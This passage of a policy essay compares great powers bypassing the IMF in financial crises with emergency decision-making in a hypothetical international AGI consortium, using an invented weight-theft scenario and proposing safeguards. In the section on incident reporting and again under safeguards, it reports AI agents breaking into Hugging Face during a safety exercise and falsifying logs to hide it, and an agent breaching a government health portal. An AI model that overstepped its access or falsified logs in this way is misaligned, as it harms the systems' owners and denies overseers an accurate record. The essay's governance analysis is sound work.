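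| Situation | Gain from override | Added chance of breakup | Value of the institution | Expected cost | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small crisis | 4 | 5% | 200 | 10 | follow the rules |
| Large crisis, no recent override | 30 | 5% | 200 | 10 | override |
| Large crisis, soon after another override | 30 | 20% | 200 | 40 | follow the rules |
| Small crisis, leader who cares less | 4 | 5% | 60 | 3 | override |

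The other members weigh staying against leaving. Suppose one of them gains 5 points in an ordinary year and loses 3 in a year when the leading state overrides the rules. Outside the institution, it could get 3 points a year from its own reserves or a regional fund. With one override every four years, membership also averages 3 points a year, so staying is just worth it. If the member then builds up its reserves, as Korea did after 1997, and can get 4 points a year outside, it will tolerate only one override every eight years.

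In the table's last row, the leading state overrides the rules in a small crisis because it places little value on the institution. The theory predicts restraint only if the leading government cares about the institution's future, and a government that expects to leave office soon may not. Stone wrote in 2008 that evidence was growing that the United States was damaging the IMF's legitimacy by abusing its position.

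The introduction to *Controlling Institutions* predicted that, as American power declined, the United States would have to show more restraint to keep international organisations legitimate. The operations of 2025 and 2026 do not look like restraint, but most of them bypassed the IMF, so they probably reduced members' trust in it less than the Mexican loan did.

### Testing the theory on IMF programmes

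If Stone is right, American influence should show up only in programmes for countries that matter to Washington and badly need money. It should make their terms easier, because the United States would be doing a client a favour. In his book, Stone examines loan size, conditions and enforcement, and concludes that American interests affected all three. Two of his articles report detailed tests, and one of them also covers whether a country gets a programme at all.

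To study access, Stone used 14,440 monthly observations of countries without a programme between 1990 and 2002. An outsider can see whether a programme started but not why one didn't, since the government may not have asked or the Fund may have refused. Stone estimated both decisions together by assuming that certain factors affected only one of them. For example, he assumed that income per head affected only a country's wish to apply, and that American aid affected only the Fund's willingness to approve.

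Countries that received American aid were 39 per cent more likely to get the Fund's approval. Aid from other rich countries made no detectable difference, and neither did voting with the United States at the United Nations. The result depends on the assumption that American aid affects approval but not whether countries apply. If countries close to Washington are also more willing to apply, perhaps because they expect favourable treatment, part of the effect attributed to the Fund's decisions is due to the countries' own.

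Stone's data on conditions cover 96 countries in IMF programmes between 1992 and 2002. He sorted the conditions into 19 categories, such as budget deficits, foreign debt and bank reform, and counted how many applied at each test date. In an average month, six applied. He measured a country's importance to the United States by the American aid it received.

American aid was associated with fewer conditions, but only in countries at least as vulnerable as the average borrower. These countries spent at least 18 per cent of export earnings on debt, owed at least a tenth of their debt at short term, and had trade equal to at least two thirds of national output. For a highly vulnerable country with a capable administration, a large increase in aid (one standard deviation) cut the number of categories of conditions by a third, from six to four in a typical programme. In a less vulnerable country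 with a weak administration, the same increase was associated with about 20 per cent more categories, though few programmes fell into that group.

Stone's explanation is that countries save their influence in Washington for emergencies. He supports this with the finding that vulnerability had no effect on conditions in countries that received no American aid. A hidden factor such as good administration seems unlikely to matter only when a favoured country is in trouble. But friends of the United States may also get more help from elsewhere in a crisis and so need to change less.

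The same data count against the view that the IMF imposes as many conditions as it can. Governments that were eager to borrow got fewer conditions than reluctant ones, and democracies got fewer than authoritarian governments. Stone concludes that critics have exaggerated the danger of an IMF that nobody controls.

The two Asian cases, however, contradict Stone's prediction that the United States will ease its clients' terms. His own study of the six crises found that it dominated the setting of structural conditions for Korea and Indonesia, and those conditions were unusually intrusive. His measure may have missed Korea's importance to the United States because Korea was rich enough by 1997 to need little American aid. But Korea clearly mattered to the United States, so the better conclusion is that Washington sometimes uses its influence to demand more. Stone's interviews at the IMF suggest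 that the United States also guarded that influence, firmly rebuffing Japan when it tried to intervene in the same two programmes.

Stone (2004) studied enforcement in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, using monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000. IMF researchers found that missed targets interrupted payments at some point in 70 per cent of programmes in the 1990s. Influential governments can then affect when the Board resumes lending and whether it softens the conditions.

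Countries with close ties to powerful states had shorter suspensions. Stone measured these ties by American aid, voting at the United Nations, and membership of the Commonwealth or the CFA franc zone, a group of mostly former French colonies whose currency France guarantees. These countries also had more suspensions, because they broke their conditions more often. In Africa, then, France and Britain intervened for their former colonies much as the United States did for its clients.

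The Fund enforced its conditions least strictly in the countries that its big shareholders watched most closely. This is evidence against a rival explanation, that enforcement is weak because the Fund's staff like to lend, since enforcement should then have been strictest in those countries. Stone also did not find that suspending a programme made a coup more likely, which weakens one excuse for leniency. Cabinets did tend to fall sooner in countries without a programme in good standing, so governments had reason to fear a suspension.

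These tests are good evidence that powerful states steer the IMF, but they cover only programmes inside it, so they cannot explain why Nixon closed the gold window, why the Fed chose the swap partners it did, or why China lends.

### Slow and small rescues

McDowell (2017) argues in *Brother, Can You Spare a Billion?* that the United States has for decades regularly made its own loans alongside the IMF's, choosing whom to help. In his account, it steps in when it believes that the IMF's response would be "too slow or too small" to protect its vital interests, and the obvious interest in a banking panic is American banks' money abroad.

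The 2008 swap lines fit this best, since the dollar shortage was disturbing American markets and the IMF had too little money to end it. The studies of who received lines also found that the size of American banks' claims mattered. Mexico in 1995 fits in part, because the IMF at first planned only a small loan but in the end committed almost as much as the Treasury.

Korea in 1997 is harder to explain with McDowell's argument. American banks had enough at stake there for Washington to organise a rollover, yet Korea drew first on money from the IMF, whose leading shareholders had made its loan bigger. His argument fails for Argentina in 2025, which already had a $20 billion IMF programme and whose earlier crises had generally not spread to the United States. It also doesn't apply to the closing of the gold window, since nobody had asked the Fund for a loan.

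Stone and McDowell disagree about which lender is quicker. Stone writes that constitutional barriers generally keep the United States from matching the IMF's speed or resources. He explains the 1995 loan and the 2008 swap lines as exceptions, since Congress restricted the ESF after the loan and the Fed set up the swap lines independently of the President. McDowell sees American lending as the remedy for an IMF that is slow and short of money.

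These accounts describe different American lenders. The Fed can lend more than the IMF within days, as it did in 2008. The Treasury can act just as quickly through the Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF), but only on a small scale. Stone's claim about the ESF has not held up well, since neither the restrictions passed after 1995 nor objections in Congress stopped the credit line for Argentina.

### Votes at home

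A government may also choose a way of lending that avoids a vote it would lose. The IMF itself can serve this purpose, because it can lend without a vote in Congress. Marc Leland, a Treasury official under President Reagan, called the Fund "a convenient conduit for U.S. influence".

Mexico is the clearest example, since Clinton turned to the ESF only when his guarantee bill was certain to fail.

The same motive helps explain why Nixon did not seek a new gold price in 1971 and why the euro-area governments set up a company in Luxembourg instead of changing a treaty. It may also be one reason the Fed lent directly in 2008, because lending through the IMF would have required a new law.

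Domestic politics explains which instrument a government uses much better than it explains which country it helps. Clinton's trouble in the House explains why he used the ESF, but not why he wanted to save Mexico. Domestic politics is also of little use in explaining China's choices, because its leaders face no comparable vote.

Domestic politics also affects when borrowers seek help. Stone found that a government was 42 per cent more likely to apply to the Fund in the year after it won an election. Mexico avoided devaluing before its 1994 election, then devalued three weeks after its new president took office. In Argentina, the Treasury's dollars helped the government postpone a decision about the peso until after the vote. By the time a government is willing to act, it may need money faster than the Fund can provide it, so some of the urgency that justifies a bypass comes from the borrower's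 election calendar.

### Rewarding allies

Powerful states might also help their friends. Stone's African study gives two examples from outside Africa. The IMF suspended lending to Pakistan after Pakistan tested a nuclear weapon, and resumed it when Pakistan agreed to help the United States against the Taliban in 2001. Pakistan's economic management was poor both times. Turkey appeared sure of IMF money through the 1990s, while it helped to contain Iraq, and seemed to lose that assurance when it refused to let American troops open a northern front in the next war with Iraq.

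This explanation fits Argentina in 2025 best, because Trump made American support depend on how Milei's party did in the midterm elections. It also fits the United Arab Emirates' request, which had more to do with status than with dollars.

Political friendship explains the earlier cases much less well. The 1971 surcharge hurt Japan most, and the gold decision surprised the same European governments that had kept their dollars to help the United States. Korea was an ally with American troops on its soil when it received its intrusive programme in 1997. China's borrowers appear to be its friends, but most of them also owed Chinese banks large sums, so Beijing had a financial reason to help them as well.

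Friendship does not fully explain even the 2025 and 2026 cases. The Treasury bought yen from a close ally but sold euros without warning the ECB, and it was probably concerned about the price of American bonds.

Most of these explanations are compatible. Domestic politics usually determines which instrument a government uses. Until about 2020, governments mostly helped countries where their own banks were exposed or whose crises risked causing panic at home, and friendship has mattered more since. Only Stone's theory explains why the other members tolerate a great power bypassing the institution.

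Greece fits Stone's theory only if the euro-area governments replace the United States as the leading state. They had the strongest interest, and the IMF's management accommodated their refusal to restructure the debt. Stone expects something like this in the European Union, where he thinks a handful of members share informal control. But letting the leading state change from crisis to crisis makes the theory harder to prove wrong.

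### Whether the bypass was needed

In both 2008 and December 1997, the essential help came from outside the IMF's Board. The IMF could not have replaced the Fed in 2008, because the ECB alone borrowed more from the Fed than the IMF could lend in total. In 1997 the IMF had no authority over the foreign banks that were pulling dollars out of Korea, so someone else had to call them together.

The excuse is weaker in the other cases, because the IMF can move quickly. In 1995 Camdessus more than doubled the planned loan to Mexico within an hour, and the Board approved it the next day. In 2008 the Board created a new lending facility faster than the Fed's staff had thought possible. In 1971 the Fund had to answer some requests for a new exchange rate within 72 hours, not much longer than the weekend at Camp David.

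Korea provides the most direct comparison. In 1997 the IMF's Board approved its loan 13 days after the formal request. In 2008 the Fed turned Korea down throughout September and agreed only on 28 October, so Korea waited longer for the Fed, supposedly the faster lender, than it had for the IMF. The Fed's dollars did come on easier terms, with no policy conditions and no programme for the central bank to negotiate.

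A good objection to this evidence is that the Fund moved quickly in 1995 and 1997 partly because its leading shareholders had already decided what they wanted, and that in 2008 it probably knew the Fed's swap lines were coming. The Fund might have been much slower if it had waited for its whole Board to agree. In a study of the six crises, Stone accepts that informal decisions bring speed and flexibility, and that governments able to provide large sums will inevitably have a bigger role. A small group was therefore probably necessary in most of these crises, but that doesn't mean it also had to decide which individual borrowers deserved help.

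Speed helps a country that is losing reserves every day, but choosing borrowers case by case harms the countries left out, as India and Chile found in 2008. It can also harm the countries chosen. In Stone's African data, favoured governments broke their conditions more often because they expected to be forgiven, and their programmes stopped more often as a result. He argues that the Fund and its favoured borrowers would both be better off if the Fund could bind itself to treat everyone alike. It cannot, because its shareholders will want an exception whenever a valuable ally is in trouble.

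Private investors also notice this favouritism. Stone found that IMF loans to countries whose crises threatened the wider system did not bring private lenders back by themselves, and he attributes this to the Fund's lost credibility. Governments had to press the banks to lend, as they did for Korea. His cases cannot show that favouritism was the cause, because these countries also had the worst crises.

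A lender can act quickly without deciding during the crisis which countries to favour, if it sets its criteria in advance. The Fed's FIMA facility comes close to this, since a country that holds US Treasuries can find out whether it is eligible before it needs the money. But countries short of Treasuries get nothing, and they are usually the ones in most trouble. The IMF's 2008 facility also set its criteria in advance, but the stigma of applying probably kept countries away.

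Lenders also have to be somewhat selective, since a lender that cannot refuse an insolvent borrower will lose its money. The Fed had a defensible reason to refuse Iceland, and it could have published that reason at the time, along with a reason for refusing India.

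## Emergency decisions inside an international AGI project

By early December 2026 no group of governments had set up a consortium to build AGI, so nobody had seen one handle an emergency. There was a plan for a hotline between two rivals, a set of voluntary promises by American companies, and several proposed designs for a consortium. The financial cases help show how well those designs would work when the strongest member wants to act quickly.

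### What governments had agreed by December 2026

In September 2026 Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. In the announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American text calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither text defines an incident. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether a stolen model would count and "who sits at each end" of the channel, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

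Later meetings added little detail. In November Bessent said that the two countries were still setting up the channel (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026, from the Russian state outlet Sputnik). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump said that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). He also told the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI (Veja, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). A joint American and Chinese AGI project therefore looks unlikely.

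Six American technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September, promising controls and audits for their most advanced models. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and said they would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

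*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and possibly an international oversight body. Such a body would inspect models built by others.

The closest thing to a joint project is the European Future AI Initiative, which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched on 2 December. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* describes a non-profit laboratory that will hire the researchers and choose the projects, with a consortium of the states as its shareholder. The governments are considering giving it 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, the output of about 11,400 chips running continuously. The laboratory should start work in the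 second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

The laboratory's stated aims include models of the physical world, learning methods and simulation, but not AGI. The founders have not yet settled which sites will provide the computing time or how the states will split it. These decisions would matter most in an emergency, because the choice of sites determines whose police can enter the building, and the split determines whose work stops first.

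### Who would vote and who would host

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sets out the best-known proposal for a true consortium. MAGIC would be the only organisation permitted to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power (the proposed limit is 10²⁴ calculations), and cloud-computing companies would enforce the ban. Members would also control exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

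MAGIC would work at a single site, cut off from the internet, in a politically neutral country. Hausenloy and colleagues give Singapore as an example, because it is stable and has good relations with both the United States and China. Many states could join the ban, but only a few selected researchers would see the most advanced work. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) adds regular vulnerability testing and strict access rules.

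Hausenloy and colleagues propose no voting rule or emergency procedure. They want staff to be able to abort a training run when a model shows dangerous abilities, but they do not name who would give the order. They also set aside the politics of getting states to agree, which is reasonable in a short paper. If a neutral country hosted the project, the strongest member could not simply send its own police into the building, but it could ask the host, a much smaller country, to send its police instead.

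*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, takes as its precedent Intelsat, the body that governments founded to build and own a global system of communications satellites. Earlier writers had mostly looked to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. The report argues that AGI will have many uses, most of them probably commercial, so a jointly owned business is a closer match than a weapons programme or a laboratory.

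Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a concrete design, with draft treaty text. The project is meant to have a monopoly on AGI, in law or in practice, and to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found it. Members would have votes according to their ownership, with the United States holding 52 per cent, and would spread control over the computing power and the models among themselves.

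With 52 per cent of the votes, compared with 16.49 per cent in the IMF, the United States could pass anything that needs a simple majority, and the others could pass nothing without it. For a decision that needed two thirds, it would have to find another 14.7 per cent. A government with that many votes has little reason to bypass the board to get its way, though it might still do so for secrecy or speed, or to avoid explaining itself to nine foreign ministries.

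Alternatives to an international AGI project would raise different problems. One alternative is to leave AGI to companies and spread their shares among investors in many countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists proposals for a worldwide cap on computing power, a framework convention and an international scheme for certifying countries' rules. The bodies set up under those three proposals would own no model that anyone could steal.

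### An invented theft

The following emergency and its figures are invented. Ten states own a consortium. The host state has 52 of the 100 votes and owns the data centres, which are on its soil. The other nine states share the remaining votes equally. The weights of the consortium's best model, which are the numbers set by training, are stored in a two-terabyte file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. The charter requires that directors get three days' notice of any board meeting.

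At two o'clock on a Saturday morning a security officer discovers that someone has copied the weights to a server abroad. At one gigabit per second the copying took about four and a half hours, and it is already over. (In the isolated building that Hausenloy and colleagues want, the thief would have to carry the file out, but two terabytes fit on a drive smaller than a phone.)

The board can meet on Tuesday. If the thieves have 8,000 chips and each copy of the model needs eight to run, they can run 1,000 copies until then. That adds up to about eight years of continuous work by a single copy, which they might spend looking for flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids.

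Someone has to immediately cut the site's connections, warn the countries at risk, ask a foreign government to seize the server, and perhaps use the consortium's own machines to find and repair the flaws first. The host government controls the building, so it can do much of this alone, and it could use any of the methods that great powers have used in financial crises.

The host could suspend a promise, as Nixon did when he closed the gold window, which the United States never reopened. The other states joined because the host had promised them the use of the model. On Saturday evening its president announces on television that it is temporarily cutting off foreign users. The host has a sound reason not to warn its partners, since the thief may have worked through a partner's account. But ministries and hospitals in nine countries lose a service they depend on, and nothing obliges the host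 to restore it.

The host country could use resources it controls at home, as the US Treasury did for Mexico and Argentina. Suppose its defence minister controls a national stock of chips that he can use without a vote, so he copies the weights to a national laboratory and starts the repair work there. Clinton's loan to Mexico broke no IMF rule, but a consortium with a monopoly on advanced AI would exist to prevent what the minister has done. The host would also have its own copy of the model.

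Directing the staff would be less visible. Officials telephone the consortium's director, who lives in the host country and needs its security clearance to enter the office. The security team first thought it 80 per cent likely that the thieves had a complete copy, but the estimate in the paper for Tuesday's board is 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, a public warning or a visit by foreign inspectors seems unnecessary. The IMF's directors relied on a similarly convenient estimate when they voted on Korea's loan in 1997.

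By Monday the host has a tool that repairs the flaws. It could give the tool to four partners whose banks and power grids connect to its own and refuse the other five when they ask, much as the Federal Reserve gave selective access to dollars in 2008. Those five would then be worse off than on Saturday, because attackers would concentrate on the unrepaired systems.

In a hypothetical emergency, the host asks the project's board to let it replace a stolen model with a stronger one. The charter forbids anyone to use a model before independent testers certify it, and the testers have refused to certify the stronger one. The board papers include a sentence allowing an exception, in this case and similar ones, when there is a high risk of widespread harm. The directors cannot approve the plan without approving that sentence, and rejecting the plan looks more frightening than approving it. The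 IMF's Board was in much the same position when it voted on lending to Greece in 2010.

The host would be right to cut the connections at once, and no sensible partner would want a vote on that. But two days later it chose who would get the tool, and a day after that it asked for the exception. By then it could have consulted nine governments by video call.

### How soon anyone would be told

The theft scenario assumes the host knows about the theft on the first night, but recent incidents make that doubtful. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on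 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

Outsiders were also the first to report a Chinese case. In October independent investigators described a "fleet" of agents, linked to the technology company Tencent, that was seeking information from a map app. Tencent then said that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting (Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026)). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the same reporters that Chinese laboratories are afraid to reveal anything that might hurt their reputation. If a rule requires a government to report an incident "when it knows" of it, the reporting period could therefore start a week late.

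A second gap affects countries outside the channel between the United States and China. Australia, which is not a party to it, said later in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, as VOA reports. The channel would not have covered that breach. Countries outside the channel learn of an intrusion when the company or the company's government decides to tell them, or when their own staff notice. Nearly every state belongs to the IMF, but a consortium of ten countries would leave out most of those that a stolen or runaway model could harm.

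Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The American government began the first step in October, when its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

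The threshold for a warning is harder to agree on. Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that closes a hospital. That would make the channel easier to run, but it would miss the theft of model weights until the thieves had used the model to cause harm. A consortium would do better to list the events that require a warning, with the theft of a model at the top, and to count the deadline from the first suspicion. This would produce false alarms, but some embarrassment for the host is less serious than its partners losing days in which they could have protected themselves.

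### Safeguards and their weak points

The consortium could adopt a fast procedure that settles beforehand who acts while the board is assembling. The host state and two others serving in rotation might be on call at any time. They could cut connections, freeze accounts and warn victims, but not release a model, start a training run or change a rule. The nearest precedent is the IMF's Emergency Financing Mechanism, adopted after Mexico's financial crisis.

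A quick procedure helps only if the strongest member wants to use it, and Nixon did not use the IMF's 72-hour procedure in 1971. Emergency procedures can also come to be used more widely, as the IMF's mechanism was in the Asian crisis. If the three states on call began to handle most of the important business, they would in effect replace the board. The risk still seems worth taking, because the host will cut the cables with or without permission, and under this procedure two other governments will be on the call when it does.

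The Federal Reserve's largely unexplained refusals in 2008 are the argument for publishing criteria before an emergency. A consortium could publish the order in which it would protect hospitals, power grids and banks, and whether it would help non-member countries. It could keep its methods for detecting intruders secret, so that a thief could not learn the detection limits and stay just below them.

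Criteria written in advance may not fit the emergency that comes. The IMF's 2002 rules for large loans did not allow for Greece's situation in 2010, and management rewrote them within days. A consortium could prevent such rewrites by delaying any change to its criteria for, say, thirty days, too late for the emergency that prompted it. The delay would be dangerous if the rules forbade the only good response, so they would have to leave the board a useful option. The IMF's rules did leave one in 2010, when it could have lent Greece a smaller sum.

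Nixon's suspension of gold sales and the exemption written for Greece both outlived the emergencies that prompted them. In the hypothetical case, the three states' emergency orders could expire automatically after 72 hours unless the board renewed them. Requiring a simple majority of votes for renewal would not restrain the host, which holds a majority by itself. With a two-thirds requirement, the host would need the support of only three of its nine partners. The charter could therefore also require the consent of five of the nine.

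The danger may still outlast the deadline, and if five governments hesitate, a connection could reopen while the thieves are still watching it. The deadline can also become a formality if orders are routinely renewed, as China's swap drawings have been. Defaulting to the safer state at the deadline would help with the first problem. An order that closes something could stay in force until the board lifts it, while an order that lets the host use a model on its own would end automatically. But closure can also be an abuse, as the partners who lost their access on Saturday would argue.

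In 1971 foreign governments held claims on gold that the US Treasury kept, and the Treasury was able to decide what those claims were worth. A consortium could avoid depending on its host in this way by encrypting its model's weights and splitting the key among seven members, so that unlocking the file would require any four of them. The host could then not decrypt the model and copy it to a national laboratory by itself.

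Security is the obvious objection. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* thought it would be hard, perhaps impossible, for a multilateral project to stop the technology from spreading. Hausenloy and colleagues also accept that security and control would be harder with a network of several laboratories than with one.

The risk of theft depends heavily on whether members hold copies of the model's weights or shares of the key that decrypts them. Suppose each of the seven members has a 2 per cent chance of being robbed in a given year. If each keeps a full copy of the weights, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is about 13 per cent. If each keeps only one of seven shares of the key, a thief has to rob four members, and the chance falls below one in 100,000. This assumes that the robberies are independent, which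 is too optimistic, because one good attack might work on all seven. Splitting the key also doesn't prevent the host from seizing the model by force while it is running, since the host's machines have to decrypt it to run it.

Even with the IMF's classified files, Stone sometimes struggled to trace how the leading shareholders had decided the size of a loan. The terms of Argentina's swap line with the US Treasury are secret, as are those of most of China's swap lines. A consortium could require a record of every emergency call and order, sent to all members the same day and published after a fixed period.

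Officials who know that others will read the record may say less in it. A detailed account of a theft is also useful to anyone planning another. The Fed manages this problem by publishing its transcripts after five years, and those transcripts are the main reason people can now judge its 2008 decisions. In the AI incidents, the agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to falsify the logs, a problem central bankers never had. The consortium would therefore have to keep its records on a system that its models cannot reach.

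**Outside review.** Much of what the public knows about the decisions on Mexico, Korea and Greece comes from the GAO's report on Mexico and the IMF evaluators' work on the other two. But the GAO answered a narrow legal question, the evaluators reported years later, and no legal challenge reversed any of the seven decisions. Reviewers of an AGI project would need to see its most sensitive secrets, and most people qualified to understand them would have worked for the project or its rivals.

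The White House accord uses a weaker form of the idea, because each company hires its own auditor. A consortium should at least let the outvoted members choose the reviewers. A review is unlikely to undo anything, but it can make the director hesitate before changing 80 per cent to 30.

### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

Mexico repaid the United States ahead of schedule, and Argentina repaid within months. When a rescue went badly, the lender lost money that it could hope to recover. Control over copied model weights is harder to recover, because a thief who returns the file can keep another copy and nobody can prove that he has not. For the same reason, if the project's board ordered the host country's defence minister to delete a national copy, the other member countries could not verify that he had deleted every copy.

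The safeguards should therefore distinguish emergency actions that can be reversed from those that can't. The host can restore a cut connection or a frozen account, so it should be free to act first and explain afterwards. It can't take back a copy of the weights after sending it to another site or government, so it should need consent beforehand, even if getting it takes a few hours. The financial institutions didn't need this distinction because nearly everything they did was a loan, which could be repaid.

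Computing power also differs from dollars. The Federal Reserve could have helped India in 2008 without taking a dollar from anyone else. Suppose a consortium of ten members has 10,000 spare chips and needs 2,000 of them for two days to check one country's critical software. It can check five members in the first two days, but the other five have to wait two more. The host is unlikely to volunteer to wait, so published criteria matter more than they did for the Fed. Members could also pledge chips in advance for emergencies, much as Korea built up dollar reserves after 1997, but idle chips are expensive and every member would be tempted to use them.

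Companies matter more here than banks did in the financial cases. Treasuries and central banks owned the tools they used to bypass the IMF. Today private companies own the strongest models, and in July 2026 OpenAI took a week to find out what its agents had done. Even a well-meaning host might be unable to tell its partners the truth on the first night of an emergency, because a contractor had not told it.

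The most serious difference is that the host of an AGI project may expect to need its partners much less in the future. In Stone's theory, the leading state holds back because it will need the institution again. In the invented example that illustrated it, a gain of 30 points did not justify a 20 per cent risk of breaking up an institution worth 200, an expected loss of 40. If the host believes that its new model will put it permanently ahead of everyone, the consortium might be worth only 20 points to it. The expected loss from the same risk is then only 4 points, so the host takes the risk.

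The partners' position gets worse at the same time. Korea had years to build up reserves so that it would not need the IMF again. A state that has joined a worldwide ban on advanced AI has given up the chance to prepare in the same way, and it may have no model of its own to fall back on when the host leaves the project.

It is uncertain whether any lead would be that decisive. VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the United States is ahead of China, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The theft would also narrow the host's lead. But a host could act on a mistaken belief about its lead, and a government whose best model has just been stolen may feel it has one last chance to use its advantage.

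For this reason the partners should keep control of something that the host needs and cannot seize over a weekend. Chips are the best candidate, because the machines and factories that make the most advanced ones are spread across several countries. Hausenloy and colleagues already rely on chip export controls to enforce their ban. If the partners agreed beforehand to stop deliveries to a host that takes the weights for itself, the host would lose its supply of new chips even if it never expected to sit on the board again. The effect would be slow, since the host would still have the chips already in its data centres. The partners would also have to agree to share the losses from stopping deliveries, and in 1971 the countries that most resented the American surcharge failed to reach that kind of agreement.
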